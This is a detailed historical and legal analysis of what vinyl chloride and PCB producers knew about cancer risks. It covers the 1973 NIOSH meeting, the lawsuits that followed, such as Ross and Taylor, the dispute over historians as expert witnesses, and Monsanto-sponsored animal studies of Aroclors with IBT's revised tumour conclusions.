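### What NIOSH heard on 17 July 1973

Rowe, Wheeler, William Rinehart of Ethyl and George Best of the MCA's staff met five NIOSH officials in Rockville, Maryland, including the director, Marcus Key. Duffield represented the European sponsors. Soffritti and colleagues write that the delegation mentioned Viola's tumours at 30,000 ppm but not Maltoni's at 250 ppm. Jones, in a 1977 NIOSH report, says that the MCA told officials about preliminary European results showing tumours in animals, without giving a dose.

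The most detailed record is *Vinyl Chloride Research Program* (Best, 1973), confidential notes that Best wrote two days later and sent to the sponsoring companies. Rowe spoke first and described Viola's work. Duffield then told the officials that a second look at Viola's slides had shown that the lung tumours were secondary growths from cancers elsewhere in the body, and he questioned Viola's handling of the animals. He said that an exhaustive examination of ICI's employees had revealed no sign of a hazard. The European rat study had "produced some tumors" but was still in progress, and the sponsors planned to publish in late 1974.

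When Donald Lassiter of NIOSH later asked about the study, Duffield replied that the exposures ran from 50 to 10,000 ppm, that 250 ppm was the lowest level at which anyone had seen tumours, and that the control animals had none.

Best had a motive to write that down, because less than two months earlier Wheeler had warned his colleagues how their conduct might look if the government did not get the information. But Best was writing privately to people who had been in the room or worked with those who had, and he mentions the figure in passing, between the range of doses and the results for the controls. His account also fits the instruction of 21 May to answer questions without volunteering anything.

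NIOSH disputed the MCA's account in 1974. According to a paper from that May, Rowe checked his notes and said that NIOSH had heard about the tumours at 250 ppm, but the notes and memories of NIOSH staff did not confirm this. In July William Lloyd of NIOSH wrote that, as best he could determine, nobody there had learned of "these findings" before 22 January 1974. Key told the Senate in August, "No mention was ever made to us about liver cancer", and added that the industry had not named the new Italian investigator.

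Best's notes are consistent with Key's testimony, since they don't mention the liver, the kidney, Maltoni or Bologna. The MCA's own chronology lists kidney and liver tumours for the companies' January meeting, but only "tumors" for the meeting with NIOSH. Most probably, Duffield gave the 250 ppm figure in answer to a question, and nobody said where in the body the tumours were. Soffritti and colleagues go too far in saying that the delegation withheld the figure, but the MCA's account leaves out the tumour sites, which were the more alarming half of the result.

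The location of the tumours would have mattered to NIOSH. Those Viola had reported were mostly near the ear, and Duffield had just cast doubt on his work. Dow had already found liver damage in its animals and slight changes in liver function in its own workers. An official told of liver tumours could have connected them with Dow's findings. Key testified that news of liver cancer would have led NIOSH to take "an entirely different course of action".

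The notes also show no sign that anyone told NIOSH about Dow's eight cancers, so the only worker data the officials heard were reassuring. When Keith Jacobson of NIOSH asked why a caller could not buy vinyl chloride for aerosols, Rowe and Rinehart said that their companies no longer sold it for that use. Wheeler said that it had gone only into paint and lacquer cans, in relatively small quantities. He may have meant Union Carbide's own sales, but Steele had written to him and one other person about hairdressers and hair spray. Two days later a Union Carbide memo reported that the meeting had "materially lessened" the chances of precipitous action by NIOSH.

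Maltoni had already presented his early results publicly at a cancer symposium in Bologna in April 1973, three months before the Rockville meeting, although no regulator seems to have noticed and the paper did not appear until 1974. The talk helps the companies' case a little, since the findings were no longer strictly secret, but it also weakens their reason for silence, because the scientist who had done the work was willing to discuss it openly.

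### Concealment or caution?

Markowitz and Rosner read these papers as a record of concealment. In their account, the companies knew from their own scientists in 1959 that 500 ppm was unsafe, kept the bone disease quiet, and then bound one another to secrecy about a cancer result at a dose that workers could legally breathe. The companies told the government as little as they could, and only when silence had become legally risky. They told workers, who had the most to lose, nothing. EWG makes the same case more strongly but less carefully. It accuses the industry of persuading Viola in 1974 to tone down a report on vinyl chloride, but the sentence it quotes is about vinylidene chloride, a different chemical. It also says that the companies made no effort to reduce exposure in their plants, but according to figures that Jones collected, average exposure at one American plant fell from 155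 ppm in 1950 to 30 ppm in 1965.

The companies say they behaved responsibly with unfinished results that belonged to someone else. In its chronology, the MCA says it accepted secrecy because it needed the European findings to design its own study without delay. Its contracts for that study and for a survey of workers' deaths required the results to be published, and it went to NIOSH on its own initiative. In *Polyvinyl Chloride*, a paper he prepared for a lawsuit against Union Carbide, Wheeler (1978) wrote that there was no evidence that his company had concealed its knowledge or acted negligently.

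Parts of this defence are accurate. Maltoni's rats were still under observation in 1973, and American companies did not own the data. The MCA paid for new research, which confirmed the danger. Key thanked the delegation for its initiative.

The claim that the results were too preliminary to share is weaker. According to Ethyl's memo, everyone agreed on what they showed, and Union Carbide's memo of 13 February reported Dow's view that the rat results were "probably undeniable". Ownership of the results does not excuse the European sponsors, and it excuses the Americans only until they asked for permission, which they got within two months. The producers could have issued a warning while new research continued, but nothing in the MCA's chronology suggests that the MCA revised the 1972 data sheet once it knew about the results at 250 ppm. Best listed that sheet among the papers he left with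 NIOSH.

### Louisville

On 28 November 1973 Duffield gave the American companies a fuller report. The Manufacturing Chemists Association's *Minutes of Meeting, Vinyl Chloride Research Coordinators* (1973) include a table of his results for each dose, with a heading for angiosarcomas. Dow, Shell, Ethyl, Goodyear and Goodrich were among the companies that attended. The group took no action on an agenda item about what companies should tell their customers. It expected the findings to become public at a cancer congress in October 1974 and urged members to be ready by then to discuss them with unions, governments and customers.

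Goodrich's representative was a doctor, M. N. Johnson. Within weeks, Goodrich had evidence of the same cancer at its Louisville plant, where John Creech, a company physician, had identified it in several men who had died. Goodrich told NIOSH on 22 January 1974 that it was investigating three deaths, and announced this publicly the next day. Soffritti and colleagues think Maltoni's results influenced Goodrich's decision to report the deaths. The minutes support that, because they record that Johnson was shown a table of angiosarcomas eight weeks earlier.

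Wheeler argued in 1978 that before 1974 only Goodrich or Goodyear could have noticed an excess of this cancer. His list of cases up to the end of 1973 has six at Goodrich, three at Goodyear, and one each at Union Carbide and Firestone. A single case at one company would not have looked unusual. But the producers were already sharing animal results through their association, and in 1972 Wheeler's own committee had postponed studies for lack of money, including a survey of deaths across the industry.

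Government inspectors were in the Louisville plant two days after Goodrich's call. Within nine days NIOSH had recommended precautions for every American plant that made PVC from vinyl chloride, and on 6 February the MCA stopped circulating its data sheet. On 9 April Industrial Bio-Test telephoned the MCA to report angiosarcomas in mice it had exposed to 50 ppm. Those results were at least as preliminary as Maltoni's were in January 1973. The MCA passed them on to three federal agencies the next day and to the press within a week.

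## What did courts make of the vinyl chloride evidence?

In October 1974 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that regulates workplace safety, cut the legal limit for vinyl chloride in workplaces to 1 ppm averaged over a working day. Manufacturers challenged the rule and lost in January 1975, in the Second Circuit's *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975). The federal appeals judges were among the first to say what an industry-funded animal study could prove, but they did not decide any company's liability because the case concerned a regulation.

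### The 1 ppm limit

By then 13 workers were known to have died. The manufacturers argued that the deaths did not justify such a low limit, because no medical witness could say whether low exposures were safe. They also cited Dow's studies of its own employees, which had found no ill effects below 200 ppm.

In reply, the judges cited the MCA's mouse study, in which mice developed liver angiosarcoma at 50 ppm. A witness from the National Cancer Institute explained why a limit of 1 ppm was not excessively cautious. For an ordinary poison, toxicologists would set the limit at a hundredth of the highest dose that had no effect. The new limit was a fiftieth of a dose that caused cancer, and nobody had found a dose that had no effect. Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice who wrote the opinion, saw no error in the Secretary of Labor's extrapolation "from mouse to man". The producers had planned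 the mouse study partly to collect data for the industry's defence.

The manufacturers also said they could not meet the limit. A consultant's report put the lowest practical level for PVC plants at 10 to 15 ppm. Clark replied that the companies "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities", and that workers could wear respirators where engineering fell short. ELR's legal commentary, *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, called this part of the ruling almost cursory.

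Clark accused the industry of "a course of continued procrastination" in protecting its workers and noted that it had kept the 250 ppm result confidential. A plaintiff might want to quote this, but Clark seems to have taken his history largely from the MCA's own press release. He also accepted the MCA's claim that it had told NIOSH about the result in July 1973, which NIOSH disputed.

The court had asked only whether the Secretary had enough evidence to act and had not been arbitrary. The law required him to protect workers even where the research was incomplete, so scientific uncertainty favoured a strict limit. In a suit for damages, the same uncertainty counts against the plaintiff, who has the burden of proof.

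### The Ross case and the private papers

Many of the companies' letters and minutes became public through a lawsuit in Louisiana. Daniel Ross worked from 1965 to 1990 at chemical plants owned by Conoco and later by Vista. He died in 1990, and his widow, Elaine, and other relatives sued the employers that year. According to the Supreme Court of Louisiana's *Ross v. Conoco, Inc.* (2002), he died of brain cancer. The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History*, a 2005 article sympathetic to the plaintiffs, gives the cause as angiosarcoma of the liver, but the court is more likely to be right.

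Her lawyer, William Baggett Jr., widened the case into a conspiracy claim against more than thirty other companies and their trade associations. He demanded their papers in discovery and received hundreds of thousands of documents. The Nation suggests that the companies hoped to swamp him. Baggett dropped his other work, and his father asked a larger law firm for help. That firm sent Markowitz and Rosner to Lake Charles in 1993 to find out whether the papers contained anything important. They found a run-down building with documents along every wall, including records of the trade association's meetings. (By the Louisiana court's dates, Baggett added the other companies only in 1994, so either the visit was later or the first papers came from the employers.)

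The Ross family and the family of Clarence Landon, a worker who had died of liver cancer, alleged battery, an intentional wrong. They said the defendants had conspired to overexpose the men to vinyl chloride without their knowing consent. They probably chose battery because many workers' compensation schemes make an exception for deliberate harm.

The Louisiana Court of Appeal's *Ross v. Conoco, Inc* (2001) quotes the families' allegations at length. They accused the producers of following a "prearranged script" at the July 1973 meeting with government officials, and of agreeing to "defocus" the cancer aspect of their studies. They also accused 3M of selling badges for measuring workers' exposure that it knew read too low, because the charcoal inside lost some of the vinyl chloride. These were claims in a petition, and the court did not decide whether they were true.

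The employers and most of the other defendants settled, for sums that neither court recorded. The families then sought punitive damages from the rest, including Goodrich and 3M. A Louisiana law in force from 1984 to 1996 allowed such damages for "wanton or reckless disregard for public safety in the storage, handling, or transportation" of hazardous substances. The remaining defendants had never possessed the gas that Ross and Landon breathed. The appeal court thought they might still be liable, because they had allegedly helped influence how the employers handled it. In October 2002 the state's supreme court disagreed. It assumed for the sake of argument that the families could prove the conspiracy, but held that the law allowed punitive damages only against companies that had possessed or controlled the chemical.

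The claim for punitive damages therefore failed for a reason unrelated to what the companies knew. The court still allowed the families to seek ordinary compensation from the remaining defendants as alleged conspirators.

### Claude Taylor's exposure

Claude Taylor's family also alleged a conspiracy, and their case was a fuller test of what the documents could prove. Taylor worked for Monsanto at its Indian Orchard plant in Springfield, Massachusetts, from 1953 to 1989. In the second half of 1954 he moved to the department that made PVC. He became a kettle operator in 1959 and breathed vinyl chloride until Monsanto closed the operation in August 1975. In March 2000 doctors found cholangiocarcinoma, a cancer of the bile ducts, in his liver. He died that October.

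Taylor's family sued 39 defendants in January 2002. Ten were left, and Monsanto was no longer a party, when the District Court in Massachusetts ended the case in *Taylor Ex Rel. Estate of Taylor v. Airco, Inc* (2007). It granted summary judgment, a ruling without trial that no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The court had earlier rejected the argument that the case should end because the family lacked medical evidence of causation. The First Circuit upheld the summary judgment in *Taylor v. American Chemistry Council* (2009). (The American Chemistry Council is the MCA's present name.)

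The table compares Taylor's exposure with the dates when knowledge of the danger changed. Its figures are based on the assumption that he started making PVC in October 1954, which gives about 250 months of exposure.

| Period | Newest finding at the start of the period | Months of exposure | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1954 to May 1959 | None; the industry accepted 500 ppm | 55 | 22% |
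| May 1959 to October 1961 | Dow's liver findings, shared privately | 29 | 12% |
| October 1961 to May 1970 | Dow's liver findings, published | 103 | 41% |
| May 1970 to November 1972 | Viola's tumours at 30,000 ppm, public | 30 | 12% |
| November 1972 to January 1974 | Maltoni's tumours at 250 ppm, confidential | 14 | 6% |
| January 1974 to August 1975 | Goodrich's cancer deaths, public | 19 | 8% |

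Only 14 of Taylor's 250 months of exposure fell in the period when the producers may have been withholding the 250 ppm result, or 12 if the period starts on 30 January 1973, the date the industry conceded. Those months probably made up an even smaller share of his total dose if exposure at Indian Orchard fell over the years, as it did at another American plant. Even if the producers had published Maltoni's result in November 1972 and Monsanto had then stopped all exposure, Taylor would have avoided only his last 33 months of it, or 13 per cent. No one can say which months of exposure caused his cancer, if any did.

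An effective warning about liver damage in May 1959 could have spared him 195 months of exposure, or 78 per cent of the total. But Dow didn't publish those findings until 29 months later, and they concerned liver damage rather than cancer.

### Failure to warn

The family brought this claim against Dow, Goodrich and Union Carbide as suppliers. Monsanto had made most of the plant's vinyl chloride itself until the late 1960s, when Dow became the main supplier. The three companies relied on the sophisticated-user defence, which in Massachusetts also covers a user who did not know of the danger but reasonably should have. The courts treated Monsanto as the user, although Taylor breathed the gas.

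There was strong evidence that Monsanto knew vinyl chloride could damage the liver. Its staff included toxicologists, physicians and industrial hygienists, and it had kept a library on vinyl chloride since the 1940s. In 1963, Torkelson of Dow spoke to a Monsanto doctor about the liver findings. The family's expert, a former NIOSH hygienist, testified that every PVC manufacturer would have known of Dow's 1961 paper.

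Monsanto learned of the cancer evidence at about the same time as its suppliers. Its doctor attended the November 1971 conference at which a Goodrich representative said that Viola's work, if confirmed, "could mean the absolute end of the PVC industry in America". Monsanto signed the secrecy pledge on 1 December 1972. It then received minutes of the January 1973 visit to Maltoni, who, by the district court's account, had already found a liver angiosarcoma in one of sixty rats at 250 ppm.

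The pledge was some of the family's best evidence that the suppliers had concealed the danger. It also helped defeat the family's case, because it showed that Monsanto was one of the companies that knew the secret.

The family replied that only a few Monsanto executives had this knowledge. Supervisors at Indian Orchard didn't learn that the gas might cause cancer in people until early 1974. The district court held that a supplier doesn't have to find out what a customer's middle managers know.

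The family also argued that the suppliers could not reasonably have relied on Monsanto to warn Taylor, because they knew from the secrecy agreements that Monsanto was not telling its workers the truth. The district court considered this question and found the reliance reasonable, but the First Circuit said the question was not relevant. In Massachusetts, reasonable reliance belongs to a separate defence for bulk suppliers, who may meet their duty to warn by warning an intermediary. A supplier to a sophisticated user has no duty to warn in the first place. Some other states consider reliance as part of the sophisticated-user defence, and the family's argument would have had a better chance there.

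The Massachusetts rule is based on the assumption that a warning to someone who already knows of the danger is superfluous. There was good evidence for that in Taylor's case. In February 1973 Dow wrote to its customers recommending that they keep average exposure to 50 ppm, and offered to help. Monsanto kept its limit at 500 ppm until the government changed the rules in 1974, so another letter to Monsanto would probably have changed little. A warning that reached Taylor himself might have done more, but the defence depended on what his employer knew.

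### Fraud

The fraud claim concerned the MCA's safety data sheet, which recommended 500 ppm as a safe upper limit. In Massachusetts, silence is fraud only where there is a duty to disclose, so the family had to identify a false or misleading statement and show who made it.

The sheet had clearly reached Indian Orchard. Monsanto's operating manual repeated, almost word for word, the sheet's 1954 assurance that fire and explosion were the only serious problems in handling the gas, and a supervisor testified that Monsanto had trained employees on the sheet. The district court was still not convinced that Taylor had ever seen it or relied on it. The court cited a similar Illinois case, *Bogner v. Airco* (2003), in which the judge held that hearing the same information from another source was not the same as relying on the sheet.

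The First Circuit based its decision on authorship instead. Dow, Goodrich and Union Carbide could comment on the 1954 draft, and all three had representatives on the committee responsible for the 1972 version. But nobody could show which company had contributed which sentence, and the judges declined to infer it.

The MCA had published both versions, so it was a more obvious target, but the family had not named it in the fraud claim. The record also contained many other statements by the suppliers about the safety of vinyl chloride, but the judges did not consider them because the family's lawyers did not rely on them on appeal. The judges also did not decide whether the data sheet was misleading.

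### Conspiracy

The conspiracy claim did include the MCA. The family said that Monsanto had defrauded Taylor by repeating the data sheet's assurances, and that the other companies had helped by producing the sheet and keeping Maltoni's results secret. Under this theory, a defendant must give substantial help to someone else's wrongdoing, know that it is wrongdoing, and intend to assist it.

The First Circuit accepted that the defendants' actions had assisted Monsanto, but found no evidence that they knew what Monsanto was telling its workers. The defendants knew that companies throughout the industry used the sheet, but not that Monsanto had copied it into its manual.

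This is a demanding standard for a document written for employers. The 1954 sheet advised that employee training should emphasise its methods for handling the gas. The judges said in a footnote that whether the defendants shared an intent to deceive workers was a closer question, and might have gone to a jury if there had been proof that they knew.

Neither court doubted that the producers had known about the animal results. The family lost because Monsanto knew too, and because the documents did not connect specific companies to specific assurances given to Taylor. Other plaintiffs may have done better. Most corporate liability cases of this type settle before a jury hears them, as The Nation notes, and settlements leave no judicial opinion. The published rulings therefore come disproportionately from cases that did not settle, and are weak evidence of how often the documents helped workers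 get compensation.

### The fight over the historians

Markowitz and Rosner used Baggett's papers in *Deceit and Denial* (2002), their history of industrial pollution. Markowitz then became an expert witness for a former chemical worker in Mississippi who blamed his liver cancer on vinyl chloride and was suing Airco and other companies in federal court in Jackson.

The companies' lawyers questioned Markowitz under oath for five and a half days. They also subpoenaed five academics who had recommended that the University of California Press publish the book. One of the main questions was whether these reviewers had checked its more than 1,200 footnotes. Blanche Wiesen Cook, a historian the lawyers questioned, called it "harassment to silence independent research".

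The companies also hired Philip Scranton, a business historian at Rutgers University, who wrote a 41-page critique accusing Markowitz of violating the professional standards of the American Historical Association. He objected that Markowitz had suggested possible reviewers to the publisher and knew who they were. He also complained of selective quotation and of statements about "industry" when the evidence concerned individual companies.

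The complaint about reviewers was weak. University presses often ask authors to suggest names, and this manuscript had eight reviewers instead of the usual two or three. The reviewers spent two days going through it with the authors, chapter by chapter. Roy Rosenzweig, the association's vice president for research, said he saw no violation of its standards in the book.

Selective quotation is a fairer criticism. The chapter on vinyl chloride takes its title, "Evidence of an Illegal Conspiracy by Industry", from Wheeler's memo of May 1973, but leaves out his condition that the phrase would apply if the companies did not disclose what they knew.

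Scranton's point about "industry" also matters more in court than it might in a history book. Markowitz and Rosner replied that the companies had formed an association that claimed to speak for the whole industry. That is a reasonable answer for a historian, but the Taylor family lost their fraud claim because they could not show which company was responsible for which statements.

Each side also attacked the other's independence. Scranton had recently testified for asbestos companies, and Elizabeth Blackmar, another of the reviewers, said he had turned himself into "a hired gun". Schachtman, a lawyer who has spent decades defending companies, says in his blog post *Counter Cancel Culture* (2020) that Markowitz and Rosner have been well paid for testifying repeatedly for plaintiffs and that they assemble their evidence selectively. He has also argued that historians should not testify at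 all, because they allow lawyers to get around the rules of evidence.

Payment does not make either side's reading of the documents wrong. Jurors can read a memo for themselves, but they may need a historian to explain who was at a meeting or what happened afterwards. The risk is that the historian also tells them what the company intended, which is for the jurors to decide.

The Mississippi trial was due to begin in February 2005, but the court moved it to September. The companies could benefit from attacking Markowitz even if no judge excluded him, because the amount a company will pay to settle depends partly on how persuasive it expects the other side's witnesses to be.

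## What did Monsanto's animal tests of PCBs show?

Monsanto was almost the only American producer of PCBs and ordered many of the animal tests itself, so plaintiffs in PCB cases can show which company was responsible more easily than Claude Taylor's family could. Between 1937 and 1975, laboratories at Harvard, in Cincinnati and near Chicago exposed animals to PCBs, and all three found liver damage. Only IBT, the laboratory near Chicago, which also tested vinyl chloride for the MCA, kept its animals long enough to look for cancer.

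Monsanto numbered the Aroclors in these tests by chlorine content. Aroclor 1242 is about 42 per cent chlorine by weight, 1254 about 54 per cent and 1260 about 60 per cent.

### Harvard, 1937

Doctors already knew that many chlorinated compounds gave workers a stubborn acne. In *The Problem of Possible Systemic Effects from Certain Chlorinated Hydrocarbons*, Drinker, Warren and Bennett (1937) asked whether the compounds also harmed internal organs. Workers who handled chlorinated naphthalenes (a related family of waxes) and chlorinated diphenyl (the older name for PCBs) had developed jaundice. One man had acute destruction of the liver in addition to cirrhosis.

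Cecil Drinker, a physiologist at the Harvard School of Public Health, had rats breathe fumes from chlorinated compounds. According to *Harvard Tests Reveal Liver Poisoned*, a 1938 article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, the least chlorinated mixture did no harm, but rats exposed to the more complex compounds developed serious liver disease. Drinker checked for hidden injury by giving exposed rats a second treatment known to attack the liver. He then proposed limits for factory air of 10 milligrams per cubic metre for the simplest naphthalene and less for the more complex compounds, including chlorinated biphenyl.

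Monsanto's staff accepted that the finding applied to their product. In an internal memo of October 1937, they acknowledged that prolonged exposure to the vapour from hot Aroclor, or swallowing Aroclor repeatedly, would cause "systemic toxic effects" in animals. The memo is early evidence of actual knowledge, though only of poisoning at high exposures. The sick workmen had handled naphthalenes as well as PCBs, so their illness is weak evidence of what PCBs did to people.

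### The Kettering Laboratory, 1956

Monsanto later paid the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati to test PCBs by themselves. Treon, Cleveland and colleagues (1956), in *The Toxicity of the Vapors of Aroclor 1242 and Aroclor 1254*, explained that earlier writers on the Aroclors had failed to distinguish PCBs from chlorinated naphthalenes. Each experimental group started with one cat, six guinea pigs, ten mice, four rabbits and ten rats. The animals breathed the vapour for seven hours a day, five days a week, while control groups breathed clean air in similar chambers.

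Aroclor 1242 did no visible harm, even at nearly 7 milligrams per cubic metre over four months, but Aroclor 1254 harmed the liver. In rats exposed to 5.4 milligrams of Aroclor 1254 for four months, the liver averaged 5.31 grams per 100 grams of body weight, against 4.15 in the controls. At 1.5 milligrams over seven months, every rat and all four rabbits had slight to moderately severe liver degeneration, and some of the mice and guinea pigs had milder changes.

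Treon's group did not firmly blame Aroclor 1254 for the liver damage, because pneumonia had spread through both the exposed animals and the controls, and pneumonia can damage the liver too. But they had seen the same liver changes in exposed animals without pneumonia. They also called the damage reversible, on little evidence. They killed the animals between one and 15 days after the last exposure, and the rat with the worst liver was the first one killed.

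The researchers nevertheless endorsed the existing advisory limit of 1 milligram per cubic metre for Aroclor 1254, two thirds of the concentration at which every rat had liver damage. For Aroclor 1242 they suggested doubling the limit. Their main reassurance was that they had needed to heat the liquids to get this much vapour into the air, so workers using them at ordinary temperatures might face little or no danger. This reasoning did not apply to workers who used Aroclors hot.

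In September 1955, some months before the paper appeared, Monsanto's medical director, Emmet Kelly, wrote to a colleague in London, "We know Aroclors are toxic but the actual limit has not been precisely defined." He worried less about the limit than that someone exposed to Aroclors might develop liver disease and sue, because he doubted that a jury would pay much attention to official limits.

### Two years of Aroclor in rat feed

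None of these experiments lasted long enough to detect cancer. Monsanto ordered longer ones after Swedish scientists found PCBs in wildlife in 1966. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) fed the three Aroclors to chickens, as described in its *Toxicity, Reproduction and Residue Study* (1970). It also fed Aroclor 1254 to dogs for two years at up to 100 ppm and saw no consistent effect on their weight, according to its *Two-Year Chronic Oral Toxicity Study with Aroclor 1254 in Beagle Dogs* (1971). The rat studies provided the most important evidence on cancer.

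IBT sent Monsanto its rat reports on 12 November 1971. For each Aroclor, it had fed groups of 50 male and 50 female rats 1, 10 or 100 ppm in their feed and compared them with 100 rats on plain feed. The control figures for Aroclors 1254 and 1260 are identical, so IBT evidently used one set of controls for both. It killed five rats of each sex in every group after three, six and twelve months, leaving 70 per group for the full two years.

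Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories' *Two-Year Chronic Oral Toxicity with Aroclor 1254 in Albino Rats* (1971) includes the following results for females at the end of the experiment. At the time, "hepatoma" covered both benign and malignant tumours.

| Aroclor 1254 in feed (ppm) | Females examined by microscope | Average liver weight (g) | Liver as % of body weight | Females with fatty liver change | Females with hepatoma |
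|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 16.3 | 3.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 22 | 16.1 | 3.10 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 19.5 | 3.84 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 15 | 32.1 | 8.62 | 10 | 1 |

At 100 ppm the females' livers weighed almost twice as much as the controls', although the rats had gained a third less weight (275 grams against 415). IBT's pathologist, Donovan Gordon, described "significant liver injury" at this dose, with fatty degeneration, swollen cells and, in the worst cases, nodules of overgrown cells that pressed on the tissue around them. The summary at the front of the report lists the fatty and overgrown cells but leaves out the phrase "significant liver injury".

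Gordon listed the two hepatomas among his liver findings, but they are missing from IBT's separate tables of each rat's tumours, where a busy reader would look for the cancer result. The tumours in those tables were mostly benign breast growths, found in 10 control rats and in 13, 11 and 15 rats at the three doses. IBT concluded that none of the tumours were related to Aroclor 1254, which was reasonable for the tumours it counted.

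Smith (1971), in *Two-Year Chronic Oral Toxicity with Aroclor 1260 in Albino Rats*, told Monsanto much the same about Aroclor 1260. He reported liver injury at 100 ppm and tumours "about the same in all groups", but his tables list three lymphosarcomas (cancers of the lymph system) at 100 ppm and none at 1 or 10 ppm. He did not comment on these three cases, which could easily be chance.

Even if IBT did everything it reported, the study was a weak test for cancer. Only 20 of the 70 rats on the highest dose of Aroclor 1254 and 26 of the controls lived the full two years. Most of the old rats had chronic lung disease. IBT examined tissues under the microscope from all the survivors but only from "selected" rats that had died earlier, for a total of between 24 and 33 rats in each group.

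Male rats fed 100 ppm of Aroclor 1254 had significantly heavier livers than the controls at three and twelve months, but not at six. IBT also attributed all these early differences to chance. That was defensible with five rats in each comparison, but Treon's group had seen the same effect in rats breathing the vapour.

### The breeding study

IBT also tested whether rats given Aroclor could reproduce. *Reproduction and Teratology Studies with Three Polychlorinated Biphenyls in Albino Rats*, by Fancher, Keplinger and colleagues, is an undated draft meant for a scientific journal. One of its five authors was Elmer Wheeler of Monsanto, to whom IBT had addressed its Aroclor 1254 report. As far as the record shows, he was not related to the Wheeler of Union Carbide who appears in the vinyl chloride papers.

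Each group of eight males and 16 females ate feed containing 0, 1, 10 or 100 ppm of one Aroclor, and IBT planned to breed them for three generations. At 100 ppm of Aroclor 1242, 7 of 16 second-generation females became pregnant in the first round of mating, compared with 14 of 16 controls. In the second round only two females had litters, too few to supply a third generation, so IBT abandoned that dose.

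Fancher and his co-authors reported this plainly but were less direct about Aroclor 1254. At 100 ppm, 18 per cent of the live-born pups in the first litters of the third generation survived to the fifth day, against 75 per cent of the controls' pups. They put this result among "erratic variations" because survival did not fall steadily as the dose rose. In another experiment, they dosed pregnant rats directly and found misplaced kidneys in 12 per cent of the fetuses they dissected at the higher dose of Aroclor 1254 and in no other group. They doubted that the chemical was the cause.

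Wheeler's name on the draft is useful to a plaintiff because he could hardly deny knowing about results that he was preparing to publish. But the effect was on fertility, so the draft would help most in a case about reproductive harm.

### "Slightly tumorigenic"

In 1975 IBT cut and examined additional sections of the rats' livers and revised its reports twice. George Levinskas, who managed toxicology at Monsanto, compared the two revised sets and wrote to Joseph Calandra, IBT's president, on 18 July. His letter (Levinskas 1975, in *AROCLOR 2-year Rat Feeding Studies*) tabulates the wording and the number of hepatomas for each product. The hepatoma counts below are from the second set, in which Levinskas believed IBT had numbered the animals correctly.

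| Product | Hepatomas | IBT's conclusion, first revision | IBT's conclusion, second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aroclor 1242 | 3 | slightly tumorigenic | does not appear to be carcinogenic |
| Aroclor 1254 | 6 | slightly tumorigenic | slightly tumorigenic |
| Aroclor 1260 | 7 | slightly tumorigenic | does not appear to be carcinogenic |

Levinskas called the second phrase "preferable" and asked IBT to use it for Aroclor 1254 too. On 4 August, Calandra (1975), in *Aroclor*, agreed to make the change "as requested". Neither man mentioned any new finding about the rats. The number of hepatomas for Aroclor 1254 had risen from two in 1971 to six. The word "tumorigenic" had already been removed for Aroclor 1260, which had the most hepatomas.

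The most innocent explanation is that Levinskas wanted the three reports to match, since two already had the milder wording when he asked IBT to change the third. A chemical is tumorigenic if it causes tumours of any kind and carcinogenic if it causes malignant ones, so a toxicologist who thought the hepatomas benign could also honestly prefer the milder wording. Levinskas's letter does not give the number of hepatomas in the controls, so nobody can tell from it how strong the effect was.

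IBT could as easily have made the three reports consistent by restoring "slightly tumorigenic" to those on Aroclors 1242 and 1260, since Aroclor 1254 had produced twice as many hepatomas as Aroclor 1242. The new phrase, "does not appear to be carcinogenic", also probably kept readers from asking how many tumours there were and at what dose, as "slightly tumorigenic" would have led them to do. The letters do not show who first suggested the change for those two reports.

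The final report on Aroclor 1254 would by itself help Monsanto defend its failure to warn of cancer, but it helps the plaintiff when read with the letters. The letters prove that IBT had told Monsanto in writing that the product caused tumours, and that Monsanto's own toxicologist had counted the hepatomas and then chosen the wording of the result that others would read. This is enough to establish notice, but it does not prove that anyone at Monsanto believed PCBs caused cancer in people.

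The letters also came after Monsanto had stopped selling PCBs for paints, sealants and carbonless copy paper in the early 1970s. A plaintiff exposed through a sealant from the 1950s cannot use a 1975 letter to show what Monsanto knew in the 1950s, and must rely on earlier work by Drinker, Treon and Kelly, which was about poisoning, not cancer.

Levinskas also complained about the rats' identification numbers, which tie each slide to one rat and one dose. For Aroclor 1254, he could not match the numbers in the original report with those in the revised one. Calandra blamed a typing error, and said that IBT had swapped the titles of the original Aroclor 1242 and 1260 reports. If he meant the 1971 reports, a swap is hard to reconcile with the one on Aroclor 1260, where the tumours are in rats numbered 99 to 314, the range that Levinskas thought correct. Calandra may have meant the first revision.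 Either way, Monsanto knew by the summer of 1975 that IBT was having trouble keeping track of what each rat had eaten.

### What other laboratories found

Renate Kimbrough, a toxicologist at the federal Center for Disease Control, published her study of Aroclor 1260 in December 1975, four months after Calandra's letter. She had fed 200 female rats a diet containing 100 ppm of it for about 21 months and kept 200 others as controls. Of the 184 treated rats that she could examine, 26 had liver cancer, compared with one of 173 controls. She also found growths that she called neoplastic nodules in 144 treated rats and no controls. When other pathologists re-read her slides in the early 1990s using newer definitions, they still counted liver tumours in nearly three quarters of the treated rats.

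Kimbrough's rats received the same product at the same dose as IBT's. In 1971 IBT had examined 15 females fed 100 ppm of Aroclor 1260 and listed no hepatomas. If those rats had been as susceptible as Kimbrough's, about two should have had liver cancer, and the chance of seeing none would have been about one in ten. IBT used a different strain and many of its rats died early, so chance could explain the 1971 result. But it is a poor explanation for why the product was called apparently not carcinogenic in 1975, after IBT had found seven hepatomas.

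The National Cancer Institute tested Aroclor 1254 on 24 rats of each sex at 25, 50 and 100 ppm, with the same number of controls. Outside reviewers considered its report in November 1977, according to records of the National Toxicology Program (NTP), which took over the institute's animal testing. The institute's scientists concluded that Aroclor 1254 was not carcinogenic under the conditions of the test. They also found nodules of overgrown liver cells in many treated rats of both sexes, with more at higher doses, and thought a few cancers of the stomach and intestine might be linked to the chemical.

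The groups were too small for this to be strong support for IBT's milder wording, though Monsanto's defenders could cite it. With 24 treated rats and 24 controls, and no tumours in the controls, at least five treated rats must have tumours for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test. If Aroclor 1254 caused liver cancer in about 14 per cent of rats, as Aroclor 1260 did in Kimbrough's study, only one such experiment in four would find five or more treated rats with tumours.

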